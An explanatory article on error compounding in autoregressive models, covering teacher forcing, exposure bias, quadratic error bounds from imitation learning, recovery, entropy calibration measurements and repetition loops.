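# Error compounding in autoregressive sequence generation: why feeding a model's own samples back in makes generation unstable

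## What happens when a model's output becomes its input?

An autoregressive model generates a sequence one step at a time, with each step depending on the ones before it. Language models generate text this way, token by token (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character). So do models of handwriting and human motion, where each step is a small set of numbers. All of these models learn from sequences that people wrote or instruments recorded. During generation, the model's own earlier output takes the place of the recorded sequence. A mistake at one step therefore becomes part of the input to later steps and can cause further mistakes, a process researchers call error compounding.

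### Training on real histories

The chain rule of probability splits the probability of any sequence into next-step predictions:

p(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

There is one factor for each of the T steps. The bar means "given", and everything to its right is the history, the earlier steps on which the prediction depends. The rule is exact, and approximation comes in only when a model's estimates replace the true factors.

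*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) uses the sentence "I took a long walk" for a related purpose. Suppose a model gives probability 0.1 to "I" as the first word, 0.02 to "took" after "I", then 0.3 to "a", 0.05 to "long" and 0.2 to "walk" (the figures are invented). The product is 0.000006. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of real sentences like this one, which is equivalent to lowering the negative logarithm of that probability, called the log loss. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so each word adds its own penalty: 2.3 + 3.9 + 1.2 + 3.0 + 1.6 = 12.0. A word's penalty is zero if the model gives it probability 1, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

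At each of these steps, the history is real text. After "I took a", the model might put most of its probability on "break" when the actual next word is "long". Training penalizes the low probability it gave "long", then computes the next prediction from "I took a long" instead of "I took a break". Williams and Zipser named this method teacher forcing in a 1989 paper on recurrent networks, where they replaced a unit's actual output with a "teacher signal" in all subsequent computation (the passage is reproduced in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?*). Lamb (2021), in *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models*, compares it to a teacher who corrects each wrong step in a student's solution so that the student can continue from there.

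Teacher forcing follows directly from the chain rule and the decision to maximise the likelihood of real sequences, as Schmidt (2019) points out in *Generalization in Generation*. Each factor in the chain-rule product is the probability of one step given the true earlier steps, so training supplies those steps as input.

### Generating from the model's own output

Generation is a loop. It starts from a special start symbol, draws a word at random according to the model's probabilities, appends that word to the history, and repeats. Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, described this as making the network "treat its inventions as if they were real". A sequence that comes out of the loop is a rollout. Here is the example sentence in training, next to one possible rollout:

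| Step | History in training | Real next word | History in generation | Sampled word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | I | (start) | I |
| 2 | I | took | I | took |
| 3 | I took | a | I took | a |
| 4 | I took a | long | I took a | long |
| 5 | I took a long | walk | I took a long | of |
| 6 | I took a long walk | (end) | I took a long of | ? |

The history stops being real data at step 2, because the "I" in the right-hand half of the table is a sample. If a user had typed "I took" as a prompt, the change would come at step 4, one step after the first sampled word. Up to step 5, the sampled words happen to form a phrase that is common in real text, so the model's predictions are as good as they would be on real text. Continuing to "I took a long bath" would not have hurt the predictions either, because it is good English even though it differs from the training sentence.

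The trouble starts at step 6, when the model draws "of". This word was unlikely, but over many steps some unlikely words will be drawn. The model now has to continue a phrase that almost nobody writes. The text may return to a normal continuation, or the next word may be odd as well. Taking the most probable word at each step, as Ranzato and colleagues did, makes a word like "of" less likely to be chosen, but the chosen word still goes back in as input.

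If every next-step prediction were exactly right, feeding output back in would do no harm. By the chain rule, the loop would generate sequences with the same frequencies they have in the real world, however long it ran. Errors compound when the model makes some next-step errors even on real histories and then predicts less accurately on the histories those errors produce. Teacher forcing allows this because the training loss is an average over real histories. Predictions on histories that never occur in real data don't affect the loss, so their accuracy depends on how well the model generalizes from real histories. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) warn in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that after a wrong choice, the model may be in a region of its state space that it never visited in training.

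In one experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to label each short frame of a speech recording with one of 180 sound classes, given the audio and the previous label. The network got 15.0% of frames wrong when given the true previous label and 46.0% wrong when it had to use its own. The first figure comes from a validation set and the second from a test set, but this probably explains little of the gap, since a network trained entirely on its own labels got 34.6% and 35.8% wrong on the same two sets. The task was an unusually hard case. The same label tends to repeat for several frames, and the researchers suspected that the teacher-forced network had learned to rely on the previous label and neglect the audio.

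### The same loop with a pen

Graves also ran the loop on handwriting. The data came from 221 people writing on a whiteboard while an infrared device tracked the pen. Each step consists of three numbers: the pen's horizontal movement since the last point, its vertical movement, and a 1 or 0 for whether it then left the board. An average letter takes more than 25 steps and an average line about 700.

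A network cannot list a probability for every possible pen movement as it can for every word. Graves's network instead outputs 121 numbers that describe a mixture of 20 bell-shaped distributions over the plane, together with the probability that the stroke ends. Log loss works as before, with a probability density in place of a probability. (A density can exceed 1, so the loss can fall below zero, and in Graves's results it does.)

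Suppose the first recorded movement in a line is 0.42 to the right and 0.10 down, in the network's scaled units. Teacher forcing feeds in that movement at the next step, whatever the network predicted. In generation, the program picks one of the 20 distributions according to their weights and draws a movement from it, say 0.47 to the right and 0.03 down. This sampled movement becomes the next input, so the network predicts even the second movement from a history that was generated rather than recorded. The sampled "I" in the text example matched a word in the data, but a sampled pen movement will hardly ever equal a recorded one, so the network's inputs are only close to those it was trained on. The pen's position on the page is the running sum of all these movements, so an error in one shifts all the ink that follows unless a later movement offsets it.

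### The data manifold, drift and the context window

A line of handwriting with 700 pen movements is a list of 1,400 numbers, leaving aside the marks for stroke ends. Almost any list of 1,400 numbers, drawn as ink, is a scribble. Only a tiny fraction look like handwriting, because each movement has to fit its neighbours, the letter it belongs to and the writer's style. The region containing these lists is called the data manifold. In geometry, a manifold is something like a sheet of paper in a room, a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. As Lamb notes, real data tend to concentrate along such surfaces. For text the term is an analogy, because text consists of separate symbols and has no smooth surface, but realistic sequences are just as rare. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word sequences, and very few of them are sentences.

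Drift is a rollout's growing departure from what real sequences look like. In the picture of the sheet, a single sampling error lifts the rollout slightly off the paper. There is no drift if the following predictions bring it back, but being off the paper can make those predictions a little worse, so that they carry the rollout further away. Graves thought this happens especially easily with real-valued data.

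The context window is the part of the history that can affect a model's prediction, and its length depends on the model. An n-gram model, the classic kind of language model, has a very short window because it predicts each word from only the preceding n − 1 words. Recurrent networks, which both Graves and Bengio and colleagues used, have a theoretically unbounded window (Ott, *Context Collapse*, 2026), but they compress all earlier input into a state of fixed size, and older material tends to fade. Transformers, the design behind current large language models, can directly use any position inside the window.

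The length of the window determines when the input stops containing any real data. Suppose a model with a three-word window is given the prompt "I took a". After it samples one word, two of the three words in its window are real. After it samples three, none are, and from then on the model works only from its own output. A longer window keeps the prompt in the input for longer, and Graves argued that a better memory makes generation more stable.

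### Where the terms come from

Two papers from 2015 established how researchers describe this problem in text generation. In June, Bengio and colleagues described the discrepancy between training on true previous tokens and generating from sampled ones. They proposed scheduled sampling, which mixes some of the model's own tokens into the training histories. In November, Ranzato and colleagues named the discrepancy exposure bias, because a model trained on true tokens is exposed only to real data and never to its own output. Both papers dealt with recurrent networks, but the concern carried over to transformers. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) still treats the mismatch between teacher-forced training and autoregressive generation as something to reduce.

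Strictly, exposure bias is the mismatch between the real histories a model sees in training and the self-generated histories it sees in generation. Many authors also use the term for the bad output that the mismatch supposedly causes, or as a synonym for teacher forcing. Schmidt objects that teacher forcing would be the cause, "if any", and exposure bias the symptom. The "if any" matters because every model trained with teacher forcing has the mismatch, but how much damage it does has to be measured.

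The problem was studied in imitation learning, where a controller is trained to copy an expert's actions, before it had its current name. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that copying leads to "compounding errors", because the controller's actions influence the situations it meets next. In one of their test cases, a kart-racing video game, a program that learns from a good driver is trained mostly on the views a good driver sees. A slightly wrong turn may bring it to the edge of the track, where it has few examples to copy and is more likely to steer wrongly again. In sequence generation, the expert corresponds to the real data, the controller to the model, and the view of the track to the history. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, treat sequence prediction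 as a special case of the same problem and credit Kääriäinen with demonstrating the effect there in 2006. Bengio and colleagues cite this line of work as a precedent.

### Errors in one rollout and decay across models

People often confuse compounding within a rollout with model collapse, which happens across generations of models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define model collapse as a degenerative process in which the data one model generates pollute the next model's training set. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate an artificial dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Performance on real text got worse over the generations, but it declined only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round.

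In model collapse, errors pass through the training data and persist in the parameters of a new model. In a rollout, the parameters stay fixed and the errors are only in the history, so starting from a new prompt removes them. The causes also differ. A model with perfect next-step predictions would not drift, but Shumailov and colleagues show that collapse occurs even if every model fits its training data perfectly, because each finite sample misses some rare events, which the next model then cannot learn. The two processes can still occur together, because the artificial datasets consisted of 64-token rollouts, and any drift within them became training data for the next model.

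Researchers define "model collapse" in different ways. *Position* (2025) examined 28 publications on the subject and found definitions ranging from any increase in error compared with training on real data alone to error that grows without bound. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) limits the term to decay over successive models. Ott uses a similar term, "context collapse", for deterioration within one long generation, which belongs with drift.

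In an intermediate case, a person or program repeatedly gives a model's finished output back to the same model. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, asked models to rephrase a sentence, then to rephrase the result, for 50 rounds. When the models chose the most probable token at every step, the chains usually fell into a short cycle. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". As in a rollout, the parameters stay fixed, but each call starts with only the latest sentence and an instruction, while a rollout keeps adding to a single history.

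## How fast can small errors grow?

Errors in a rollout can level off or grow linearly, quadratically, or exponentially with its length, depending on what happens after a mistake. The calculations use the sequence length T, which many papers call the horizon and write as H, and the one-step error ε, which measures how wrong the model is on the next step when its history is real data. For text, ε is the probability of a mistake such as "of" after "I took a long". A reasonable word that differs from the recorded one, such as "bath" instead of "walk", doesn't count as a mistake.

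### When one mistake ruins the output

Some outputs are worthless unless every step is right, such as a long calculation. The first step is right with probability 1 − ε. If it is, the second is right with the same probability, so both are right with probability (1 − ε)². For T steps,

P(no mistakes) = (1 − ε)^T

A model with ε = 0.001 has a probability of 0.999^1000, or about 37%, of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that this probability halves about every 70 steps at an error rate of 1% and every 700 steps at 0.1%. For small ε, the probability depends almost entirely on the product εT, so an output ten times as long needs an error rate ten times lower to have the same chance of containing no mistakes. Yann LeCun has used this formula to argue against autoregressive language models.

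Miranda lists three assumptions behind the argument: the error rate is the same at every position, mistakes are independent, and no mistake can be repaired. The formula doesn't require full independence, because it covers only runs without mistakes and so isn't affected by whether later mistakes cluster after the first. But it does require ε to be the same for every error-free history. Suppose the model never errs on half of all prompts and errs at a rate of 0.002 per step on the other half. The average error rate is still 0.001, but the chance of a flawless 1,000-step output rises from 37% to 57%, because the model always succeeds on the easy half and succeeds 14% of the time on the hard half.

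The assumption that errors can't be repaired matters most. A story with one odd word is still readable, and an agent that mistypes a command can type it again. For outputs like these, the number of bad steps is more informative than the chance of having none.

### When a mistake spoils everything after it

Ross and Bagnell derived a bound on this number for imitation learning. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument. The first mistake falls on step t if the model gets t − 1 steps right and then errs, which has probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case the model never gets back on track, and all T − t + 1 steps from there on are bad. Multiplying each probability by its cost and adding up gives

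εT + ε(1 − ε)(T − 1) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T−1) ≤ ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which is about εT²/2. The inequality holds because every factor (1 − ε) is at most 1. With ε = 0.0001, the bound is 50 bad steps for a sequence of 1,000 and 200 for a sequence of 2,000. Doubling the length quadruples the bound, because the longer sequence has twice as many places for a first mistake and each mistake can spoil twice as many steps on average.

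If the model never recovers, the bound is close to the exact expected number of bad steps when εT is well below 1. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the exact figure is 48 and the bound is 50. With ε = 0.001, the exact figure is 368 and the bound is 500. The difference grows because more runs make their first mistake well before the end, and a run that is already off track cannot go off track again. With the same ε and T = 10,000, the bound is 50,000 bad steps, more than the sequence contains, while the exact figure is about 9,000. The quadratic law therefore describes the early part of the decline, before most runs have failed.

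The published theorem gives a bound of T²ε, twice as large, because ε is an average over all steps and mistakes may be unevenly spread. Suppose a model has an average ε of 0.0001 over 1,000 steps, with all of the error probability at the first step. It then errs there with probability 0.1, and an error makes all 1,000 steps bad. That gives 100 bad steps on average, compared with 50 if the risk were spread evenly. Ross and Bagnell constructed an example in which the expected number of bad steps is exactly T²ε.

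Ross and colleagues also report an example by Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts each output from the one before. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

The same formula describes a program that copies a single bit a thousand times, each time from its last copy, and accidentally flips it with probability ε per copy. After one flip, every later copy is wrong until a second flip restores the bit. With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the formula gives an average of 284 wrong copies from an average of only one copying error. For small εT, the average number of wrong copies is again about εT²/2.

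A better learning algorithm cannot always avoid quadratic growth. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that for any algorithm that learns from a limited number of demonstrations, there is some problem on which its total error grows with the square of the length, even if it can query the expert during training. In situations that never came up in training, the algorithm has no information about what the expert would do or where each action leads. The follow-up paper *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows that knowing where actions lead lowers the worst-case growth to T^1.5, because the learner can plan a way back to familiar situations. In text generation, where each action leads is always known, because the next history is just the old one with a word added. But the bound also grows with the number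 of possible situations, and there are so many possible texts that the guarantee is of little practical use.

These are worst cases, and the errors on common tests are often much smaller. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, trained plain imitation on standard simulated control tasks, using 25 expert runs for each. The model matched the expert's score of 500 on a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart, and averaged 5,349 against the expert's 5,496 on a two-legged walking task. The researchers think these tasks are too simple to reveal compounding, because the networks can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and enough data can push ε close to zero.

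### Adding recovery

A small change to the model removes the quadratic growth. Suppose a rollout is always in one of two states, on track or off track. From on track it goes off track with probability ε at each step. From off track it returns with probability r, so an average excursion lasts 1/r steps. In the long run, departures and returns must balance. If b is the share of bad steps, then (1 − b)ε = br, and therefore

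b = ε/(ε + r)

With ε = 0.001 and r = 0.1, slightly under 1% of steps are bad. The table gives the expected number of bad steps for the same ε, starting on track:

| Sequence length T | No recovery | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 368 | 284 | 83 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 4,750 | 901 | 99 |

In the right-hand column, a sequence ten times as long has ten times as many bad steps, so growth is linear and the quality of the text doesn't fall with length. This requires recovery to be fast relative to the length of the sequence. With r = 0.001, an excursion lasts 1,000 steps on average, so recovery helps little in a sequence of 1,000 steps. This column also reproduces Kääriäinen's 284, because a program that can correct an error only by making another has r = ε.

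A single recovery rate can understate the share of bad steps when some errors are much harder to recover from than others. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses a chain with two off-track states, one for each type of error a language model can make when it calls software tools. A syntax error produces an error message, which prompts the model to fix it. A valid call that does the wrong thing runs without an error message. As an invented example, suppose the two types are equally common, with a total ε of 0.001, and the recovery rates are 0.5 for syntax errors and 0.01 for silent ones. In the long run, nearly 5% of steps are then bad, and silent errors account for 98% of them. Using the average recovery rate of 0.255 in the simpler formula would give only 0.4%.

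Evidence of a mistake doesn't guarantee recovery either. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The error behind the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the end, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the study includes only failures, it cannot measure how often agents recover in general, but it does show that a run can stay off track for a long time despite evidence of the error in its record.

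### Whose recovery?

Imitation learning has a related quantity, the recoverability parameter, written u or μ. It is the largest extra loss that one wrong action by the model can cause if the expert takes over right afterward. It is small when the expert can steer back within a few steps, but it can be as large as the number of steps left when recovery is impossible, as when a car has gone over a cliff.

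Ross and colleagues proved that the total number of extra bad steps is at most uTε, which grows linearly with T if u doesn't depend on T. With u = 10, ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 10 bad steps. The two-state chain gives the same figure for r = 0.1, since an average excursion there also lasts 10 steps. But in this theorem, ε is the model's error rate on its own rollouts, including the parts that are off track, and a low error rate on real histories doesn't guarantee a low one on rollouts.

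The parameter u also describes what the expert could do, while r describes what the model does. Spencer and colleagues show the difference with a toy problem that has one good state. One action keeps the expert there, and a different action returns it from any other state in a single step, so u = 1. The demonstrations never leave the good state, so they never include the action that leads back. A model trained on them may fail to recover from a mistake for the rest of the run, and its cost can grow as T²ε. If the expert needs k steps to recover, training that includes the expert's corrections on the model's own rollouts, as in DAgger, reduces the cost to kTε. If even the expert cannot recover, no training method avoids quadratic growth.

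Demonstrations that contain some trouble fall between these cases. If the model reaches each situation at most C times as often as the expert does, Spencer and colleagues show that plain imitation does worse than the expert by at most the smaller of CuTε and T²ε. With C = 5 and u = 10, the earlier example has at most 50 bad steps. People's writing contains typos and false starts followed by normal text, so a language model presumably sees some examples of recovery in training, but it will see fewer examples of recovery from mistakes that only models make.

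A model can also learn a habit that prevents recovery. A driver who is braking now will usually be braking a moment later, so a driving model can predict well by repeating its previous action. Spencer and colleagues use this to explain why a car that brakes by mistake may keep braking. The shortcut makes ε small on the expert's drives, but it also makes r small on the model's own drives, because the model repeats its wrong actions. The speech network that relied on the previous label probably had the same problem. When the researchers added the previous action to the walking model's input, its average score fell from 5,349 to 4,451, although scores varied too much between runs to be sure of the effect.

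### When errors are distances

A predicted pen movement or joint angle is rarely exactly right, so errors in real-valued sequences are better measured by their size. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) extends recoverability to this setting. The recoverability parameter is at most μ if changing an action by some amount changes the expert's total future cost by at most μ times that amount. A similar condition on the model leads to a law for how errors grow.

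Take a system with a single correct next value, such as a swinging pendulum. Let d(t) be the distance between the generated value and the true one at step t. At the next step, two things add to the distance. The model would have been wrong by up to ε even with the true value as input. It also receives an input that is off by d(t), and this shifts its output by up to L·d(t), where L says how much the model can stretch a difference between two inputs (mathematicians call it the Lipschitz constant). Together,

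d(t + 1) ≤ L·d(t) + ε

Starting from d(0) = 0, the distance is at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. After T steps,

d(T) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1))

The table gives this sum as a multiple of ε:

| Stretching factor L | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 64 | 170 |
| 1.1 | 16 | 1,164 | 137,796 |

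When L is below 1, each old error shrinks at every step, and the total cannot exceed ε/(1 − L), which is 10ε for L = 0.9. When L is exactly 1, old errors persist unchanged and the total is at most Tε. When L is above 1, old errors grow and soon become much larger than the new ones. After ten steps, the value in the last row is still less than three times the value in the first, so a short test could easily miss the difference.

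Venkatraman (2017) proves the formal version in a thesis chapter based on Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*. When L is above 1, the theorem allows the error to grow in proportion to L^T. This growth does occur in a model that multiplies its input by a number above 1, because the model also multiplies any initial error by that number at every step. But L is a worst case over all inputs. Most models stretch some differences and shrink others, and a bounded quantity such as a joint angle cannot keep growing exponentially.

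A model with L below 1 shrinks errors, but it also shrinks the real differences between starting points, so its forecasts lose information about where they began. In the thesis, Venkatraman describes forecasts of a fireplace video that converge to the average image, which keeps the error bounded but loses the motion of the flames. Models whose output keeps varying tend to have L close to 1, so a slight error in training can push L above 1.

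*Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, by Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues, reports this happening in a linear model of a toy slot car. Each step multiplied deviations in the model's least stable direction by 1.0122. Retraining the model on corrections to its own forecasts lowered the factor to 0.9986. For 50-step forecasts, the average error was 0.0125 before retraining and 0.0120 after, on a scale where the whole track has length 1. For 300-step forecasts, it was 0.54 before and 0.029 after. The original model's error thus grew by a factor of 43 between the two lengths. The recursion with L = 1.0122 gives a factor of 44, though the match is this close partly by luck, because the measured errors are averages over whole forecasts. On a second slot car recording, the error of the model trained in the ordinary way rose only from 0.0073 to 0.0087.

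The recursion also assumes that all errors push in the same direction. Errors in a pen's movements add up in its position, as with L = 1. If each of 700 movements is off by 0.01 in the same direction, the pen ends up 7 units away from where it should be. If the errors are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and the typical distance is about 0.01 × √700, or 0.26. Errors are less likely to cancel when a flawed history biases the model consistently. *Clean Forcing* (Wang, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gave a video generator the same partly finished frames with either a clean or a degraded history. About 95% of the resulting difference in its predictions was the same regardless of the random noise used. This suggests that the harm from a bad history is not mainly random, though it doesn't establish that errors at successive steps point the same way.

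Handwriting has no single correct next movement, so a line that ends far from a particular recording may still be legible. For such sequences, d is better understood as the distance from the data manifold, and the recursion is an analogy rather than a theorem.

### Mistakes that raise the error rate

Text has something similar to stretching. In the two-state chain a rollout is simply on or off track, but a history with ten mistakes may be worse than a history with one. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with an equation in which each step's chance of error rises by c times the sum of the chances at all earlier steps. If the rate on a clean history is ε, the rate at step t is then

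ε(1 + c)^(t−1)

This is growth by a constant factor, like stretching with L = 1 + c. With ε = 0.001 and c = 0.01, the error rate is 0.27% at step 100 and 14% at step 500. The formula gives a probability above 1 shortly before step 700, so it must fail before then. The paper offers the formula as an intuition and does not fit it to data. The formula also leaves out recovery, because an old mistake does as much harm as a recent one.

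There is some evidence that error rates do rise this way. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models on repetitive tasks with a definite answer at each step. If mistakes were independent and equally likely throughout, accuracy would fall exponentially with length, as (1 − ε)^T does. The data ruled this out and instead matched curves in which earlier steps raise the error rate of later ones. The fitted accumulation factors were between 1.003 and 1.10, where 1 would mean independent mistakes. Tasks this repetitive may not be typical of ordinary writing.

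Teacher forcing measures ε but not r, L or c, which depend on how the model behaves after an error. A model that does better than another on real histories can therefore do worse in generation. A model with ε = 0.0001 that never recovers produces about 48 bad steps in a sequence of 1,000. A model that makes errors ten times as often, but recovers after ten steps on average, produces about 10.

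## What does drift look like in generated text, and how large is it?

Drift is hard to measure in text because a rollout has no correct version to compare it with. After a few hundred words, even a flawless rollout will have little in common with the document its opening came from. One solution is to track how uncertain the model's predictions are as the rollout gets longer.

### The entropy test

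The log loss averages the penalty −log p over the words of real documents. Averaging the same penalty over words that the model itself generates gives its entropy:

log loss at step t = average of −log p(real word t | real history)

entropy at step t = average of −log p(sampled word t | generated history)

With natural logarithms, both are in units called nats. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average penalty, is easier to picture. The five words of "I took a long walk" had a total penalty of 12.0, or 2.4 per word, so the perplexity was about 11, the same as for a choice among 11 equally likely words.

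If a model's probabilities were exactly right, its rollouts would have the same statistics as real text, and the average entropy of its predictions would equal its average log loss on human text at every step. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced this comparison as a test in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model that passes entropy calibrated. They found that log loss on human text stays level or falls slightly through a document, so a calibrated model's entropy should do the same. Rising entropy means the predictions become less certain, and the sampled words more erratic, the longer the model runs.

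A model can pass this test and still generate bad text. A unigram model, which draws each word according to its overall frequency and ignores the words before it, has the same entropy at every step, but its output is incoherent. The averages can also hide failures that offset each other, such as gibberish in some rollouts and endless repetition in others.

A model can predict real text almost perfectly and still fail the test badly. Braverman and colleagues describe a model that is exactly right except that, at each step, it has a 1/T chance of switching permanently to random words. This is the two-state chain without recovery. For T = 1,000, an average of 37% of the words in a 1,000-word generated document are random. The chance of never switching is 0.999^1000, also about 37%, so the model gives every real document of that length at least 37% of the correct probability. This adds at most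 about one nat to the log loss of the whole document, or 0.001 nats per word.

### Measurements on early models

Braverman and colleagues tested two recurrent networks and two transformers. They started more than 500 rollouts from passages of real text and measured the entropy of the 700th generated word. The table gives their results as perplexities:

| Model | Training text | Perplexity on real text | Perplexity of rollouts |
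|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| Recurrent network | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 (transformer) | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 |

GPT-2 had the best score on real text and the largest increase in entropy. Its entropy rose from 3.2 nats per word at the start to 4.1 by step 700, equivalent to going from a choice among about 24 equally likely words to a choice among about 61.

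Part of GPT-2's increase may not be due to errors. Its training and validation data were not public, so the researchers used *New York Times* articles as the real text. GPT-2 learned from a much wider range of web pages, and a rollout that begins as a news article can shift into naturally less predictable kinds of writing. This doesn't explain the increase in the other three models, because the researchers tested each on the same kind of text it was trained on.

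Generated text can drift from its subject while staying grammatical. In one published sample, the Google Billion Words transformer was given the opening of a press release about a company called Bluepoint Games. The continuation places the company in Vancouver, then describes the games of BlueKai, reports an acquisition by BluetoothQ Interactive, and ends with BlueMountain of Redwood City, California. Most of the sentences would be plausible in a press release, and each new name resembles an earlier one. The sample isn't typical, because Braverman and colleagues looked for prompts that produced unusually long continuations.

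### Larger models drift almost as fast

Cao and colleagues repeated the test on 19 models from four families: Pythia (410 million to 12 billion parameters), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). These were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each model continued Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-103 dataset, stories from a Reddit forum for writing prompts, and solutions to programming contest problems. The prompt included the first 128 tokens of the human text, and the models generated up to 1,024 more by sampling from their unadjusted probabilities. Each curve of entropy against length averages 5,000 samples.

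In every family and on every dataset, entropy was higher than log loss and the gap widened with length. To see whether larger models do better, the researchers took the average gap per step, called the calibration error, and fitted a power law:

calibration error ∝ (number of parameters)^s

An exponent s of zero means that size makes no difference, and a more negative exponent means faster improvement. The table compares the fitted exponents with predictions from a theory based on how common rare words are:

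| Dataset | Predicted s | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Programming solutions | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Increasing model size reduces calibration error much more on code than on prose. On prose (s = −0.13), a model ten times as large has 26% less calibration error, and halving the error takes a model about 200 times as large. On code (s = −0.35), a model ten times as large has 55% less error, and halving it takes a model about seven times as large. Larger models predict real prose better, but their entropy on prose rises at about the same rate as in smaller models.

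The theory starts from the idea that a rare word can derail a rollout. A model has to give some probability to words it has hardly ever seen, because they do occur in real text, so it will occasionally draw one. Cao and colleagues reduce this to a toy model that learns only how often each word occurs in m words of training text. It generates normally until it draws a word that it saw exactly once in training. From then on, it draws from a more random distribution whose entropy is higher by a constant C. If q is the chance of drawing such a word at any one step, then for small qt the entropy at step t is about

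H(t) ≈ H(0) + qtC

For a model that never recovers from an error, the total excess over T steps grows quadratically and is about qCT²/2, where q is the error rate and C is the excess each bad step adds.

How quickly q falls with more training data depends on how common rare words are. In many kinds of text, the frequency of the i-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/i^α. If α is above 1 and the vocabulary is unlimited, q is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). For the programming solutions, α is 1.5, so a thousand times as much data makes q ten times smaller. For the stories, α is 1.114, and a thousand times as much data only halves q, because the extra text keeps introducing new words that occur just once. Real language models learn far more than word counts, but ideas and combinations of words may have a similarly long tail of rare cases.

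The measured exponents roughly agree with the predictions, but this supports the theory only weakly. There are only three datasets, and the formula doesn't strictly apply to Wikipedia, where α is 0.918. The theory also describes the effect of more training data, while the experiment compared models with different numbers of parameters, so the comparison assumes that data and parameters grow in proportion. α is a property of the text, so it can't explain why the newer families improve faster with size than the older ones on the same text. Cao and colleagues suspect that the cause is cleaner and less varied data late in training. The newest models they tested date from 2024, so the exponents may not hold for those in use at the end of 2026.

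### Too much entropy and too little

Cao and colleagues sorted excerpts from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's Wikipedia continuations by entropy and printed random examples from the top, middle and bottom of the range. At around 2.5 nats per token, the text reads like an ordinary article with some strange details. At around 5 nats it stops making sense, as in "Kiwi tossed with autoimmune syrups and served on the rocks". At 7.6 nats it consists of fragments of web code and stray symbols. These samples confirm that some rollouts become incoherent, and that the rise in entropy isn't just a change of topic or style.

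The excerpts with very low entropy were also poor. One was a long numbered list of tropical storms. Another, at 0.07 nats per token, was an apparently memorized article about an episode of *The Office*. An automatic score of similarity to human writing was lower at both ends of the entropy range than in the middle.

People who use chatbots seldom see text degenerate into symbols, partly because they rarely use base models with plain sampling. Developers usually suppress improbable words during generation and train the models further to follow instructions. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered entropy in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, which made them steadier, but raised the log loss on human text, meaning that the tuned models gave less probability to much of what people actually write. Larger Qwen2.5 models changed more, and the largest ended up with too little entropy. Llama 3's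 calibration error instead grew after tuning, which the researchers suspect was due to a problem with its tokenizer settings. They also prove that a correction could in principle remove the excess entropy without raising log loss, but their procedure requires too much computation to be practical.

### Repetition loops

Always choosing the most probable word avoids rare words, but it often leads to repetition. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, trained a 750-million-parameter transformer on Wikipedia text and had it continue articles this way. For an article about a lunar crater, the model wrote one sentence about the crater's age and then repeated "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" over and over. In the dataset's human text, only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

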